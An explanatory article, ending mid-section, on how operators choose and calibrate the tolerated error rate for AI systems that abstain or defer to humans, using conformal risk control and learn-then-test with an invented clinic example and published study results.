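# Who chooses the tolerated error rate when an AI system may abstain or defer

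## How a system that can abstain or defer is tuned to an error target

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning system answer some cases and withhold an answer on the rest. A program that reads scans may return a diagnosis for the clear ones and nothing for the blurred ones. A customer-service model may answer a question or hand it to a person. Some of the answers will be wrong, and every withheld case either becomes somebody's work or goes unanswered. An operator can trade wrong answers against withheld ones by changing how readily the system answers.

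*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the idea of tuning a system that can abstain to an error target back to Chow, who worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who in 2017 chose the cut-off for answering so that the error rate among answered cases stays under a target with high probability. Two later methods, conformal risk control and learn-then-test, extend this to many other measures of error. In both, an operator supplies the tolerated error rate, α, and the method searches for a setting that keeps the system's average loss at or below it. Somebody has to choose α because the mathematics only guarantees, under certain conditions, that the system stays within it.

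### The patient-message example

In an invented example, a clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, that receives 10,000 patient messages a month and either answers each one itself or passes it to a nurse. Real clinics have reason to be more careful. The *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), in which clinicians rated AI-written replies to 51 messages, concluded that a human still has to review replies before they go to patients.

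For each message, the assistant drafts a reply and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1, which ought to be higher when the draft is more likely to be right. The score might be the probability the model assigns to its own answer, or a number it generates when prompted to rate its confidence. The assistant does not answer if the score is below a threshold, λ. If λ is 0.70, the assistant sends the patient a draft that scores 0.74, but passes the message to the nurse if the draft scores 0.66.

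To choose λ, the clinic needs a calibration set of labelled cases kept apart from training. Suppose it has 999 past messages, and clinicians have marked the assistant's draft reply to each one as right or wrong. The clinic also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad one output is. The simplest loss is 1 when a wrong reply goes out and 0 when a right reply goes out or the message is passed to the nurse. The risk is the average of this loss over the messages the assistant will receive. Nobody can observe the risk directly because most of those messages do not exist yet, so the clinic uses the calibration set in their place.

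### Abstention and deferral

A system abstains when it gives no answer, and defers when it passes the case to a person or to another system. The threshold is calculated the same way for both, which may be why people often don't distinguish them. The patient will notice the difference, though, because they get no reply if the system abstains but do get one from the nurse, who can also make mistakes, if it defers.

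Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this difference into training. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for each case it declined. They replaced it with the loss of the person who then decides the case. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent when that loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never errs. The loss usually varies, which they illustrate with a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented tumours. Its low confidence is a reason to defer to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting such tumours, the patient is better off with the detector's uncertain guess.

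A deferral rate therefore cannot show by itself whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, makes this argument and counts the outcome of human review as part of the system under test. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) likewise treats deferral as a decision about where to send a case, not just a refusal to answer. In the clinic, assigning a loss of 0 to every deferred message means assuming either that the nurse makes no errors or that the nurse's errors should be counted elsewhere.

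A system can abstain or defer because an operator applies a threshold after the model has produced its answer, or because developers trained the model to choose "I don't know" as an answer. The operator can change the threshold at will. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model, distinguishes these two approaches and notes that an application may use both. The methods below tune the operator's threshold. A trained "I don't know" reflects how cautious the training examples were, and changing λ does not affect it.

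### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for computing a threshold from α and a calibration set. The loss must have a largest possible value, B, and for any single case it must never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The clinic's loss meets both conditions. B is 1, and a stricter threshold can turn a wrong reply into a deferral, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0, but it can never turn a deferral into a wrong reply. Some threshold must also be strict enough to keep every loss at or below α, and the clinic meets this condition with a threshold that passes everything to the nurse.

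The remaining condition is that the data must be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration messages and the next new message are equally probable in any order. Messages drawn at random from one steady stream meet this condition, but a calibration set from July and a new message from the middle of the flu season may well violate it.

The clinic then takes the least strict threshold λ that satisfies

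(total calibration loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases. With n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the condition reads (wrong replies + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most 49 wrong replies in calibration. Suppose that at λ = 0.70 the assistant would have answered 760 of the 999 messages and got 49 of them wrong. That gives exactly 0.050. At 0.69 a fiftieth wrong reply slips in and the figure becomes 0.051. So the clinic deploys 0.70. Over a month of 10,000 messages the assistant can then expect to answer about 7,600, and the guarantee caps wrong replies at 500 on average.

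The guarantee depends on the extra B in the numerator, which counts the unknown loss on the next message as the largest possible loss. If the loss on that message, number 1,000, were known, the clinic could add it to the calibration set and choose the least strict threshold that keeps the average of all 1,000 losses at or below 5%. This ideal threshold does not depend on which message arrived last, so by exchangeability the last message is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and its expected loss at the ideal threshold is at most 5%. The clinic cannot compute the ideal threshold without knowing the last loss, but that loss cannot exceed 1, so the rule counts it as 1. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one, and a stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the expected loss on the new message is also at most 5% at the clinic's threshold.

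Angelopoulos and colleagues also showed that if the cases are independent and the scores spread smoothly, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), here 0.048. An assistant accurate enough to answer everything and still stay under α will do better. Otherwise, because the rule picks the least strict threshold that qualifies, a clinic that sets a limit of 5% should expect to get close to 5%.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have collected, but the clinic has only one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that with 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, there is a 48% chance of drawing a calibration set that leaves the true error rate above α. This figure is for prediction sets, where the system returns a list of candidate answers and errs if the right one is missing, but the clinic's loss of 0 or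 1 behaves in the same way. Close to half of all clinics that follow the rule faithfully will therefore have an error rate somewhat above their own limit, and the rest will be somewhat below it.

### Why the selective error rate needs a different method

Many operators would rather bound the selective error rate, which is the share of the assistant's replies that are wrong. At λ = 0.70, 49 of the 760 replies were wrong, or 6.4%, although only 4.9% of all calibration messages received a wrong reply. Which of these two rates α should bound is a separate question.

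The selective error rate violates the condition that conformal risk control relies on. Suppose that at λ = 0.90 the assistant answers 400 calibration messages and gets 10 wrong, a rate of 2.5%, and that the 100 least confident replies are all correct. Raising the threshold just past those replies leaves 300 answers with the same 10 errors, so the stricter setting has a higher error rate, 3.3%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) attributes the problem to the rate being a fraction whose numerator and denominator both change with the threshold.

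*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing as a running total. Keeping the selective error rate at or below α is equivalent to keeping this total at or below zero on average. Each right answer that the system lets through lowers the total by α, and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. At α = 0.05, it takes nineteen right answers to offset one wrong one. The total rises and falls as the threshold loosens, and it may cross zero many times. An operator who takes the loosest threshold at which the calibration total looks acceptable may therefore have picked a point where it is low by chance. Wang and colleagues constructed an exact counterexample in which a rule of this kind, from earlier work on language models, misses its target. For losses in general, Angelopoulos and colleagues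 proved that without the never-rising condition their 2022 rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

### Learn-then-test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) dropped the never-rising condition by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The clinic first lists candidate thresholds, say the ten values 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α, so the clinic treats the threshold as unsafe unless the data overturn that hypothesis.

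The clinic then computes a p-value for each candidate. For a 0-or-1 loss this is an exact binomial calculation. Take λ = 0.90, with 10 wrong among 400 answered. If the true selective error rate were 5%, 400 replies would contain 20 wrong ones on average, and the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be 0.0094. Such a good result would be a rare fluke for an unsafe threshold, so it counts as evidence that the threshold is safe. Here are the invented calibration results for five of the ten candidates, with α = 0.05:

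| Threshold λ | Answered | Wrong | Selective error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.0090 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.0094 |
| 0.85 | 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 0.034 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 760 | 49 | 6.4% | 0.97 |

The p-value cutoff depends on the failure probability, δ, which is the accepted chance that calibration yields a system whose true risk exceeds α. If the clinic sets δ = 0.10 and tests a single candidate, it can accept any p-value up to 0.10. If it tests ten candidates with the same cutoff, all ten are unsafe, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The clinic therefore has to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of passing even one unsafe candidate.

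The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each candidate at δ divided by the number of candidates, here 0.01. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass, and the clinic deploys 0.90, the less strict of the two. Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The clinic fixes an order before looking at the data, usually from strict to loose, tests each candidate at the full 0.10, and stops at the first failure. With this method, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, even though its observed error rate of 4.0% is under the limit, so the clinic deploys 0.85. The assistant then answers about half of the month's messages, compared with about 40% under Bonferroni. The choice between the two methods, which few people at the clinic will have heard of, determines whether the nurse or the assistant handles a thousand messages a month.

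The order in which thresholds are tested can also make the procedure fail. With a 5% error target and δ = 0.10, a threshold needs at least 45 answered messages to pass, even if every answer is correct, because 0.95⁴⁴ is still above 0.10. If the sequence begins at a threshold with only 30 answers, the first test fails and testing stops there. In their experiment on selective classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 answered calibration cases.

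The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk at the deployed threshold is at most α. For the clinic, this means at most a one in ten chance of deploying a threshold whose true selective error rate is above 5%. The guarantee does not limit how far above 5% that rate could be. MAPIE's *Risk Control*, the documentation of a software library that implements both methods, states that conformal risk control bounds an expectation and requires exchangeable data, while learn-then-test bounds a probability and requires independent draws from one distribution, a somewhat stronger assumption.

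Sometimes no candidate passes, and every message goes to the nurse. This is not rare with weak models and small calibration sets. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied a closely related procedure to eleven small open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with 200 calibration questions for each set and δ = 0.05. At a tolerated error rate of 20%, the procedure found a threshold for three of the 22 model-task pairs. At 10%, it found none. One of the models left without a threshold got only 8.1% of its test questions wrong while answering nearly all of them, but 200 calibration questions were too few to establish that its error rate would stay under 10%.

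Learn-then-test is no longer the only way to control the selective error rate, though Angelopoulos (2026) still calls it the "standard baseline". That paper, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the average-loss guarantee holds without the never-rising condition if the rule for picking the threshold is stable, meaning that the risk barely changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration set. Any instability adds slack to α. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among answered images, the estimated slack was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly under 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly over with the corrected one. Learn-then-test was much more cautious than either.

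That slack was estimated by resampling the data, without a general proof, and worst-case guarantees require far more. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds the possible excess over α for any loss between 0 and 1. With 100 candidate thresholds and 1,000 calibration cases, the bound is 0.056, which is more than the clinic's entire 5% target. With 10,000 cases, it falls to 0.018. Wang and colleagues avoid the excess by starting from a threshold already certified as safe on separate data and loosening it by a limited number of steps. In their experiments, this allowed some extra answers, but few when the starting threshold's error rate was already close to the target. For a clinic that has a thousand labelled messages and needs a firm guarantee, learn-then-test remains the sensible default.

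### What the methods leave to somebody

The original papers leave the choice of error rate to the user. In *Learn then Test*, α and δ are "chosen in advance by the user". The paper offers 10% as a representative δ and says α "will vary depending on the risk function". *Conformal Risk Control* introduces α as "a user-specified error rate (e.g., 10%)". In the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022), the user also picks the measure of risk. Later work still takes the tolerated risk as given. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the "central calibration problem" is to find the threshold that meets a risk constraint while answering as many cases as possible. Shen writes that "A deployment specifies a maximum tolerable risk",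 without mentioning a person who chooses it.

"The user" in these papers is whoever runs the calibration. At the clinic that could be the vendor of the assistant, a contractor, or the medical director. It is very unlikely to be a patient. Whoever it is has at least five things to settle, and no theorem settles them:

- The tolerated error rate, α. Both methods will accept 1% or 20% and do their best to meet it.
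- The failure probability, δ, where the method uses one. It is the chance the clinic takes that the assistant is worse than promised without anyone knowing.
- The loss. The clinic's loss gives a wrong reply about parking the same weight as a wrong reply about a dose, and gives a deferred message no weight at all.
- The calibration data: which messages, from which months and which patients, how many of them, and whose judgment decides that a reply was wrong. Shen found that a threshold certified on one kind of question does not carry over to another.
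- The confidence score. Angelopoulos and Bates call the choice of score "an important engineering choice", since a poor score leaves the guarantee intact and makes the system much less useful. It also determines whose messages wait for the nurse. Two scores can meet the same α on the same data and send different patients to the queue.

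## What the tolerated error rate measures and what meeting it costs

A clinic that sets α at 5% still has to decide what the 5% measures. It could be a share of all messages or only of those the assistant answers. It could hold for each kind of patient or only on average, and for this clinic or only on average across many clinics that follow the same rule. The choice can more than double the number of wrong replies that "5%" permits, and it changes the nurse's workload.

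### Joint and selective error

Suppose the assistant answers 4,000 of the month's 10,000 messages and passes 6,000 to the nurse. The joint error rate counts wrong replies against all 10,000 messages, so a 5% limit allows 500 of them, which is 12.5% of the replies that go out. The selective error rate counts wrong replies against the 4,000 answered messages, so a 5% limit allows 200. The answer rate connects the two:

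joint error rate = selective error rate × answer rate

The answer rate is never above 1, so a system that keeps its selective error rate under 5% also keeps its joint error rate under 5%. The reverse does not hold, and the gap between the two rates widens as the system answers less. An assistant that answered 500 of 10,000 messages and got every one of them wrong would have a joint error rate of 5%.

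The joint rate suits a medical director who wants to limit the number of wrong replies in a month, while the selective rate is more useful to a patient who has just received a reply. A weakness of the joint rate is that any deferral lowers it, even random deferral. If 24% of the assistant's drafts are wrong and the clinic sends a random 59% of messages to the nurse, the joint error rate drops below 10%, but 24% of the assistant's replies are still wrong. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out that a system which lets nothing through trivially meets a joint limit. The paper's definition therefore limits the selective error rate and sets a minimum answer rate, both of which must hold with the stated confidence.

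A short phrase in a contract can settle what the error rate measures. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital whose agreement with its supplier caps faulty outputs at 5% "of all released answers", which makes the cap a selective limit.

### Patients for whom the rate is higher

Now suppose the error rate is 4% for nine tenths of patients and 14% for the remaining tenth, who might be people writing in a second language. The average is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%, so the clinic meets its limit. But the smaller group gets wrong replies three and a half times as often as everyone else, and receives 28% of the wrong replies. The guarantee allows this. Error rates do differ between groups in deployed systems, such as police face matching.

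No method can guarantee each patient an error rate of at most 5% without assumptions about the distribution, though such a guarantee would be better. Jessica explains this limit in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University. The post is about prediction sets, and it criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presented conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The same limit applies to a system that answers or defers.

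One patient's message could belong to a class of almost identical messages so narrow that only one message in a million falls in it. A calibration set of 999 messages has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them. Two worlds could be identical except that in one of them the assistant's draft is wrong for every message in this class. The calibration data will nearly always look the same in both worlds, so the clinic will choose the same threshold and treat this patient's message the same way. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution must also hold in the world where any reply the assistant sends this patient is wrong. A 5% joint limit would therefore let the assistant answer the message at most about one time in twenty, and a selective limit would practically never let it answer. The same reasoning applies to every other message, so a clinic that met this guarantee for all of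 them would have an assistant that does almost nothing.

The clinic can get around this problem under some conditions. If the same question about opening hours arrives hundreds of times, the clinic can measure how often the assistant gets it wrong. If the clinic is willing to assume that similar messages have similar error rates, it can use evidence from one to judge another, but the guarantee is then only as good as that assumption.

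Guarantees for groups are possible, and Jessica warns against dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one gives a guarantee only on average. To guarantee an error rate for each group, the clinic has to define the groups before it looks at the results, know which group a message belongs to when it arrives, and have enough labelled messages from each group. It can then calibrate a threshold for each group.

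The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A group that sends a tenth of the 999 calibration messages has about 100, and at an answer rate of 76% the assistant would answer 76 of them. With a 5% selective limit and δ = 0.10, learn-then-test does not certify the threshold if even one of those 76 replies is wrong, because the p-value is then 0.101. A group with a true error rate of 2% would get 76 correct replies in a row only about one time in five. So the assistant may defer a group's messages only because the group is small.

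Stricter limits take more cases to establish. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* calculates that, for a threshold fixed in advance, it takes 299 answered cases with no errors to establish a 1% limit at δ = 0.05, and 2,995 to establish 0.1%. Each group that gets its own guarantee needs its own cases. If the clinic wants the guarantees to hold for all groups at once, it also has to divide δ among them, which raises the number of cases each group needs. Separate guarantees for women and for patients over 70 do not guarantee the limit for women over 70.

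### Which clinic, and when

Conformal risk control limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets, while learn-then-test limits it for the individual clinic with probability 1 − δ. For the same loss, with 999 calibration messages and a 5% joint limit, conformal risk control accepts a threshold that produced 49 wrong replies in calibration, while a learn-then-test check of a single threshold at δ = 0.10 accepts at most 40. A clinic that wants to be 90% sure about its own error rate therefore has to use a stricter threshold and give the nurse more messages. Even then, the guarantee applies to the error rate over a population of messages, not to any single reply.

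Some methods adjust the threshold as results come in and keep the error rate near α only in the long run, so they allow a terrible first month if later months make up for it. Khosravi and Huo object that a hospital held to a contract cannot offset an early cluster of failures with better results later. They want a limit that holds at every moment of one hospital's stream of cases. Their theorem comes close, but it lets the error rate exceed α by a margin that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers released. The guarantee is therefore loosest at the start, when the hospital has the least experience with the system.

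### The smallest share a system must withhold

Before calibrating anything, a clinic can calculate part of what it would give up by setting a strict α. Let μ be the base error, the average loss if the assistant answered every message. If μ is at or below α, the assistant can answer everything. If μ is above α, it has to withhold some answers. Kotte (2026) derives the minimum it must withhold under a selective limit in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*.

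Let p be the share of cases the system answers. The base error is the sum of the loss on the answered cases and the loss the system would have incurred on the withheld ones. If the system respects its limit, the answered cases contribute at most αp. No loss exceeds 1, so the withheld cases contribute at most 1 − p. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

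If the model is wrong on 24% of cases (μ = 0.24) and the tolerated error rate among answered cases is 10% (α = 0.10), the system must withhold at least 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%, of cases. In the clinic, 2,400 of 10,000 drafts would be wrong. With a perfect confidence score, the assistant would withhold 1,556 drafts, all of them wrong. It would then answer 8,444 messages and get 844 wrong, which is 10%. A better model or a higher tolerated error rate can lower the 15.6% minimum, but more calibration data or a better statistical test cannot.

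A clinic that sets the same limit for every group may have to defer more messages from some groups than from others. If 14% of the drafts are wrong for one group and 4% for another, a 5% selective limit forces the clinic to defer at least 9.5% of the first group's messages but doesn't require it to defer any of the second's. The groups then have the same protection against wrong replies from the assistant, but the first group waits for the nurse more often.

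Real systems usually withhold far more than the floor, and Kotte separates two reasons. One is that confidence scores are imperfect. If a score is pure noise, the selective error rate is μ at every threshold, so the system can meet a lower limit only by answering nothing. The other is that outputs can be partly wrong. If a system extracts data from medical records and gets exactly 24% of every record wrong, no output is worse than the rest, so withholding some leaves the average at 24% however good the score is.

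### How often models could meet a limit

Kotte tested how often a limit can be met in practice with six open-weight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters), Gemma-3 4B and Ministral 8B. The eight datasets covered finding names in text, filling in structured records, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. Kotte combined the models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and limits from 5% to 20%, for 716 configurations. Each used 60% of the data for calibration and 40% for testing, with δ = 0.10.

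The simplest of three statistical tests found an acceptable threshold in 51 configurations. The most powerful found one in 80, or 11%, which left about nine in ten configurations without a guarantee. None of these thresholds exceeded its limit on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data, the most powerful test certified 409 thresholds and one exceeded its limit, which is within what the guarantee allows.

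The base error explains most of this. On structured records, the average loss was about 3%, and nearly every model could meet a 10% limit. Kotte notes that these records came from templates, which may have made them easy. On the other three kinds of task, the base error was far above 10%, and hardly any configuration passed at that limit. For the five smaller models, the floor alone required withholding an average of 40% of the name-finding cases, 58% of the factual questions and 36% of the multiple-choice questions.

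The confidence scores did not help much either. A common measure of a confidence score is the probability that it ranks a good output above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores based on the model's own token probabilities reached about 0.54 on news articles. The best general score was self-consistency, the share of ten repeated answers that agree with the model's main answer. It reached 0.71 on the news articles and about 0.8 on factual questions, but it requires ten extra runs of the model for each case.

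Relaxing the limit let more configurations pass, but most still failed. At a 30% limit, 16% of the name-finding configurations passed, along with 8% of those for factual questions and 11% of those for multiple choice. At 40%, the figures were 28%, 13% and 19%. Kotte calls such limits realistic and useful for triage when the alternative is no guarantee. That may be true for sorting documents, but a clinic seems unlikely to want a guarantee that allows up to 40% of its replies to be wrong.

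Stronger models have a lower average loss, μ, which lowers the floor. On the news articles, μ fell from 0.42 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.33, 0.26 and 0.24 for successively larger ones, and the floor at a 10% limit fell from 35.6% for the smallest to 15.6% for the largest. The largest model had a valid threshold once the limit was 25%, and at 30% it could answer everything.

The task matters as much as the model. In Shen's experiments with small models, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of a set of school science questions under a 20% error limit, but only 43.6% of a set written to trigger common misconceptions.

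These models are all weak by current standards, but better models still have to withhold a minimum share of cases if operators give them harder work. *READY or Not* tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on clinical audits in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury. Without human review, the systems got between 24% and 34% of the audits wrong. To meet a 10% error limit, the best system would have to withhold at least 16% of cases, about the same as Kotte's largest model on news articles.

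### How the answer rate changes with α

Khosravi and Huo show most clearly what each step in α gains. Their method handles questions one at a time and keeps a running tally for each of 15 candidate thresholds. A threshold's tally grows a little whenever an answer it would let through is right and shrinks a lot whenever one is wrong, with the changes sized so that an unsafe threshold's tally is not expected to grow. By a standard result in probability, the chance that an unsafe threshold's tally ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The system answers using the loosest threshold whose tally has passed a similar mark, raised to account for the number of candidates, and abstains until one has.

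They ran the method on eight sets of questions with known answers, at six values of α, ten times each. The selective error rate stayed within the limit in all 480 runs. The share of questions answered varied enormously, as these five sets show:

| Question set | Model | Base error | α = 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | Fleming-R1 | 31.5% | none | none | 29.4% | 39.4% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
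| CaseHOLD (legal holdings) | Saul-7B | 34.0% | none | none | none | 23.2% | 49.8% | 75.1% |
| MedNLI (inference from clinical notes) | Fleming-R1 | 21.0% | none | 19.4% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0% | none | 56.2% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-Math | 5.0% | 71.7% | 94.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

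On MedQA, no threshold was valid for an error limit of 5% or 10%. The system answered 29.4% of the questions at a 15% limit and 82.1% at a 30% limit. With a base error of 31.5%, a system with a perfect confidence score would have to withhold only 14.4% of the questions to meet a 20% limit, but the method withheld 60.6%. Some of the difference comes from flaws in the confidence score, and some from abstaining while the system collects evidence, which takes up a large part of a run of about a thousand questions.

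The answer rate rises unevenly as α increases. On the clinical notes, moving α from 15% to 20% added about four points. Moving it from 20% to 25% added 68, because α had passed the base error of 21% and little was left to filter out. An operator who picks 20% because it is a round number could be giving up two thirds of the system's usefulness or preventing a real increase in errors. Here the looser limit raised the selective error rate from 6.7% to 20.7%, so the stricter one was preventing many errors.

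The hospital in Khosravi and Huo's opening example tolerates an error rate of at most 5%. At that limit, their method answered nothing on any of the four medical question sets. For the main results, they compared it with three older methods that calibrate once on held-out data. They set the tolerated error rate, α, for each question set to the smallest of six values at which at least one of the older methods would answer any questions. They used 20% for all four medical sets, though all three older methods still refused to answer on one of them, a Spanish health licensing exam. This rule is sensible for comparing methods, but it bases α on what the methods could achieve, without considering how many wrong medical answers anyone would accept.

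### When the data change

Conformal risk control and learn-then-test both need new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Khosravi and Huo's method allows the data to change, but its guarantee loosens as the change grows. Kotte tested fixed thresholds on data unlike the data used to set them, applying thresholds from news articles to social media posts and Wikipedia, and thresholds from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers, often by a wide margin. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 56% of its answers wrong on the Google questions. In the two transfers that stayed within the limit, the system answered almost nothing.

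The test was harsh because the base error on the new data was at least 40% in every transfer, so even a perfect threshold would have had to withhold at least a third of the cases. The result is a good reason not to carry a threshold from one task to another, but it does not show how quickly a clinic's own threshold will become outdated. An earlier run of Kotte's experiments used a milder test, calibrating the threshold on the first part of each dataset and testing it on the rest. The threshold failed to meet its limit in 15 of 25 configurations. However, a reader who works with health insurance claims commented under Jessica's post that they had expected Covid to ruin the coverage of conformal predictions, and it did not. This is one anecdote about predicting costs, but it suggests that a large change in the world does not always cause a large change in the errors.

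Kotte also tried an adaptive method, which moves the threshold after each case, and it failed in 14 of 16 transfers too. This finding deserves little weight because the update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after errors, so a system that is doing badly answers more when it should answer less.

A monitor that checks its evidence continuously, and abstains whenever that evidence is insufficient, stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. It needs feedback on whether each draft was right, including the drafts it withheld. Kotte proves that if an operator learns only about the answers that were sent, no system that keeps answering can be guaranteed to stay within the limit under every possible change in the data. The clinic would therefore have to compare the assistant's unsent drafts with the nurse's replies and have somebody check the drafts that were sent. Jessica points out that,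 in general, robustness to change always requires some knowledge or assumption about what kind of change to expect.

### Errors after deferral

A deferred message has a loss of 0, so α does not count the nurse's mistakes, whichever rate the clinic chooses. It also does not count the harm to a patient who gets no reply because the system abstained.

*READY or Not* puts the reviewers back into the calculation:

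overall success = answer rate × success among answered cases + (1 − answer rate) × reviewers' success

The study assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive, but did not measure this. Under this assumption, no combination of system and reviewers could exceed 90% overall, because no system did better than 90% on the cases it kept. To reach an overall target of 76%, Claude Opus 5 had to send 22.4% of cases to review, GPT-5.4 39.2% and Kimi-K2.7-Code 67.7%. Gemini-3.1-Pro had to send every case, because it used only five distinct confidence values and no cut-off between them met the target.

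The study also reports the minimum reviewer accuracy at which each result holds, which is 69% for Claude Opus 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. With GPT-5.6-Luna, a review team slightly less accurate than assumed would make the deployment fail. *READY or Not* acknowledges that the cases reviewers receive may well be harder than average, since the system keeps the ones it is confident about. A reviewer who gets 90% right across all audits may do worse on these.

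A stricter limit also gives reviewers more to do. Suppose the clinic starts with a selective limit of 10%. The assistant answers 8,000 messages and gets 800 wrong, and the nurse answers 2,000 and gets 3% wrong, which is 60. Patients receive 860 wrong replies. The clinic then tightens the limit to 5%. The assistant now answers 4,000 messages and gets 200 wrong, and the nurse answers 6,000. If the nurse still gets 3% wrong, the total falls to 380. But if the tripled workload raises the nurse's error rate to 12%, the nurse gets 720 wrong and the total rises to 920, even though the assistant meets the stricter limit. In this example, the stricter limit leaves patients worse off once the nurse's error rate passes 11%. Neither *READY or Not* nor the other studies here measured how reviewers' accuracy changes with workload, so their results can't be used to locate that point in a real clinic.

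A low α does not guarantee an improvement over having no assistant. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* shows that, if people do equally well on the deferred cases with and without the system, the system reduces errors only if it errs less often on the cases it answers than people would have. Those cases tend to be the easy ones. If the nurse would have got 2% of them wrong and the assistant gets 5% wrong, then 4,000 answered messages bring 120 additional wrong replies, even though the assistant is within its limit. A clinic that knows only the nurse's overall error rate cannot make this comparison, because it needs the nurse's error rate on those 4,000 messages.

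Kotte's appendix gives the best α as the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. This formula treats the cost of each withheld case as fixed, but for a nurse with a growing queue, that cost depends on how many other messages the assistant has withheld.

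## What counts as an error and how heavily it counts

Suppose the clinic replaces its right-or-wrong loss with a finer one, in which a reply that could kill a patient scores 1 and an ordinary mistake, such as giving the wrong opening hours, scores 0.001. An assistant that answers every message and makes an ordinary mistake in every reply then has a risk of 0.001, which is one-fiftieth of the limit α = 0.05. Under the old loss, its risk would have been 1. A tolerated error rate of 5% therefore has no meaning until somebody decides how to score each kind of reply between 0 and 1.

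In conformal risk control, the threshold depends on the size of the losses relative to α. If the clinic multiplies every loss and α by ten, the threshold stays the same, because the largest possible loss, B, also grows tenfold. But if the clinic scales down the losses and leaves α alone, it can loosen the limit without meaning to. Suppose the worst harm on the clinic's list is an emergency hospital visit, which scores 1. Somebody points out that a patient could die, so the clinic scores death at 1 and divides every other score by ten. If α stays at 0.05, a limit that allowed 500 emergency visits a month now allows 5,000.

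Published values of α are in different units. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured how far a predicted category was from the right one on a tree of categories and divided the distance by the tree's depth, 14. Their α of 0.05 therefore allows an average error of 0.7 steps on the tree. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which passes questions from a helpful model to a more cautious one, scores the severity of unsafe answers from 0 to 3. Its α of 0.30 allows answers to score an average of 0.30 points above the safest available answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same limit would be 0.10.

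An average of 0.30 points could come from three answers in ten that are each one point too severe, or from one in ten that is three points too severe. Similarly, if a lethal dose scores 1 and wrong parking directions score 0.01, a clinic that limits the average loss implicitly treats one lethal dose as equal to a hundred wrong directions. It can avoid this by instead limiting the share of messages whose loss exceeds some level. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this needs only a new loss, which is 1 above the level and 0 otherwise. Parking mistakes then never add up to a lethal dose, but any harm just below the level is not counted.

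### Missed problems and false alarms

The assistant can err by reassuring a patient who needs a doctor or by sending a healthy patient to the emergency room. The clinic's original loss function scores each error as 1. The clinic could instead count only the first kind.

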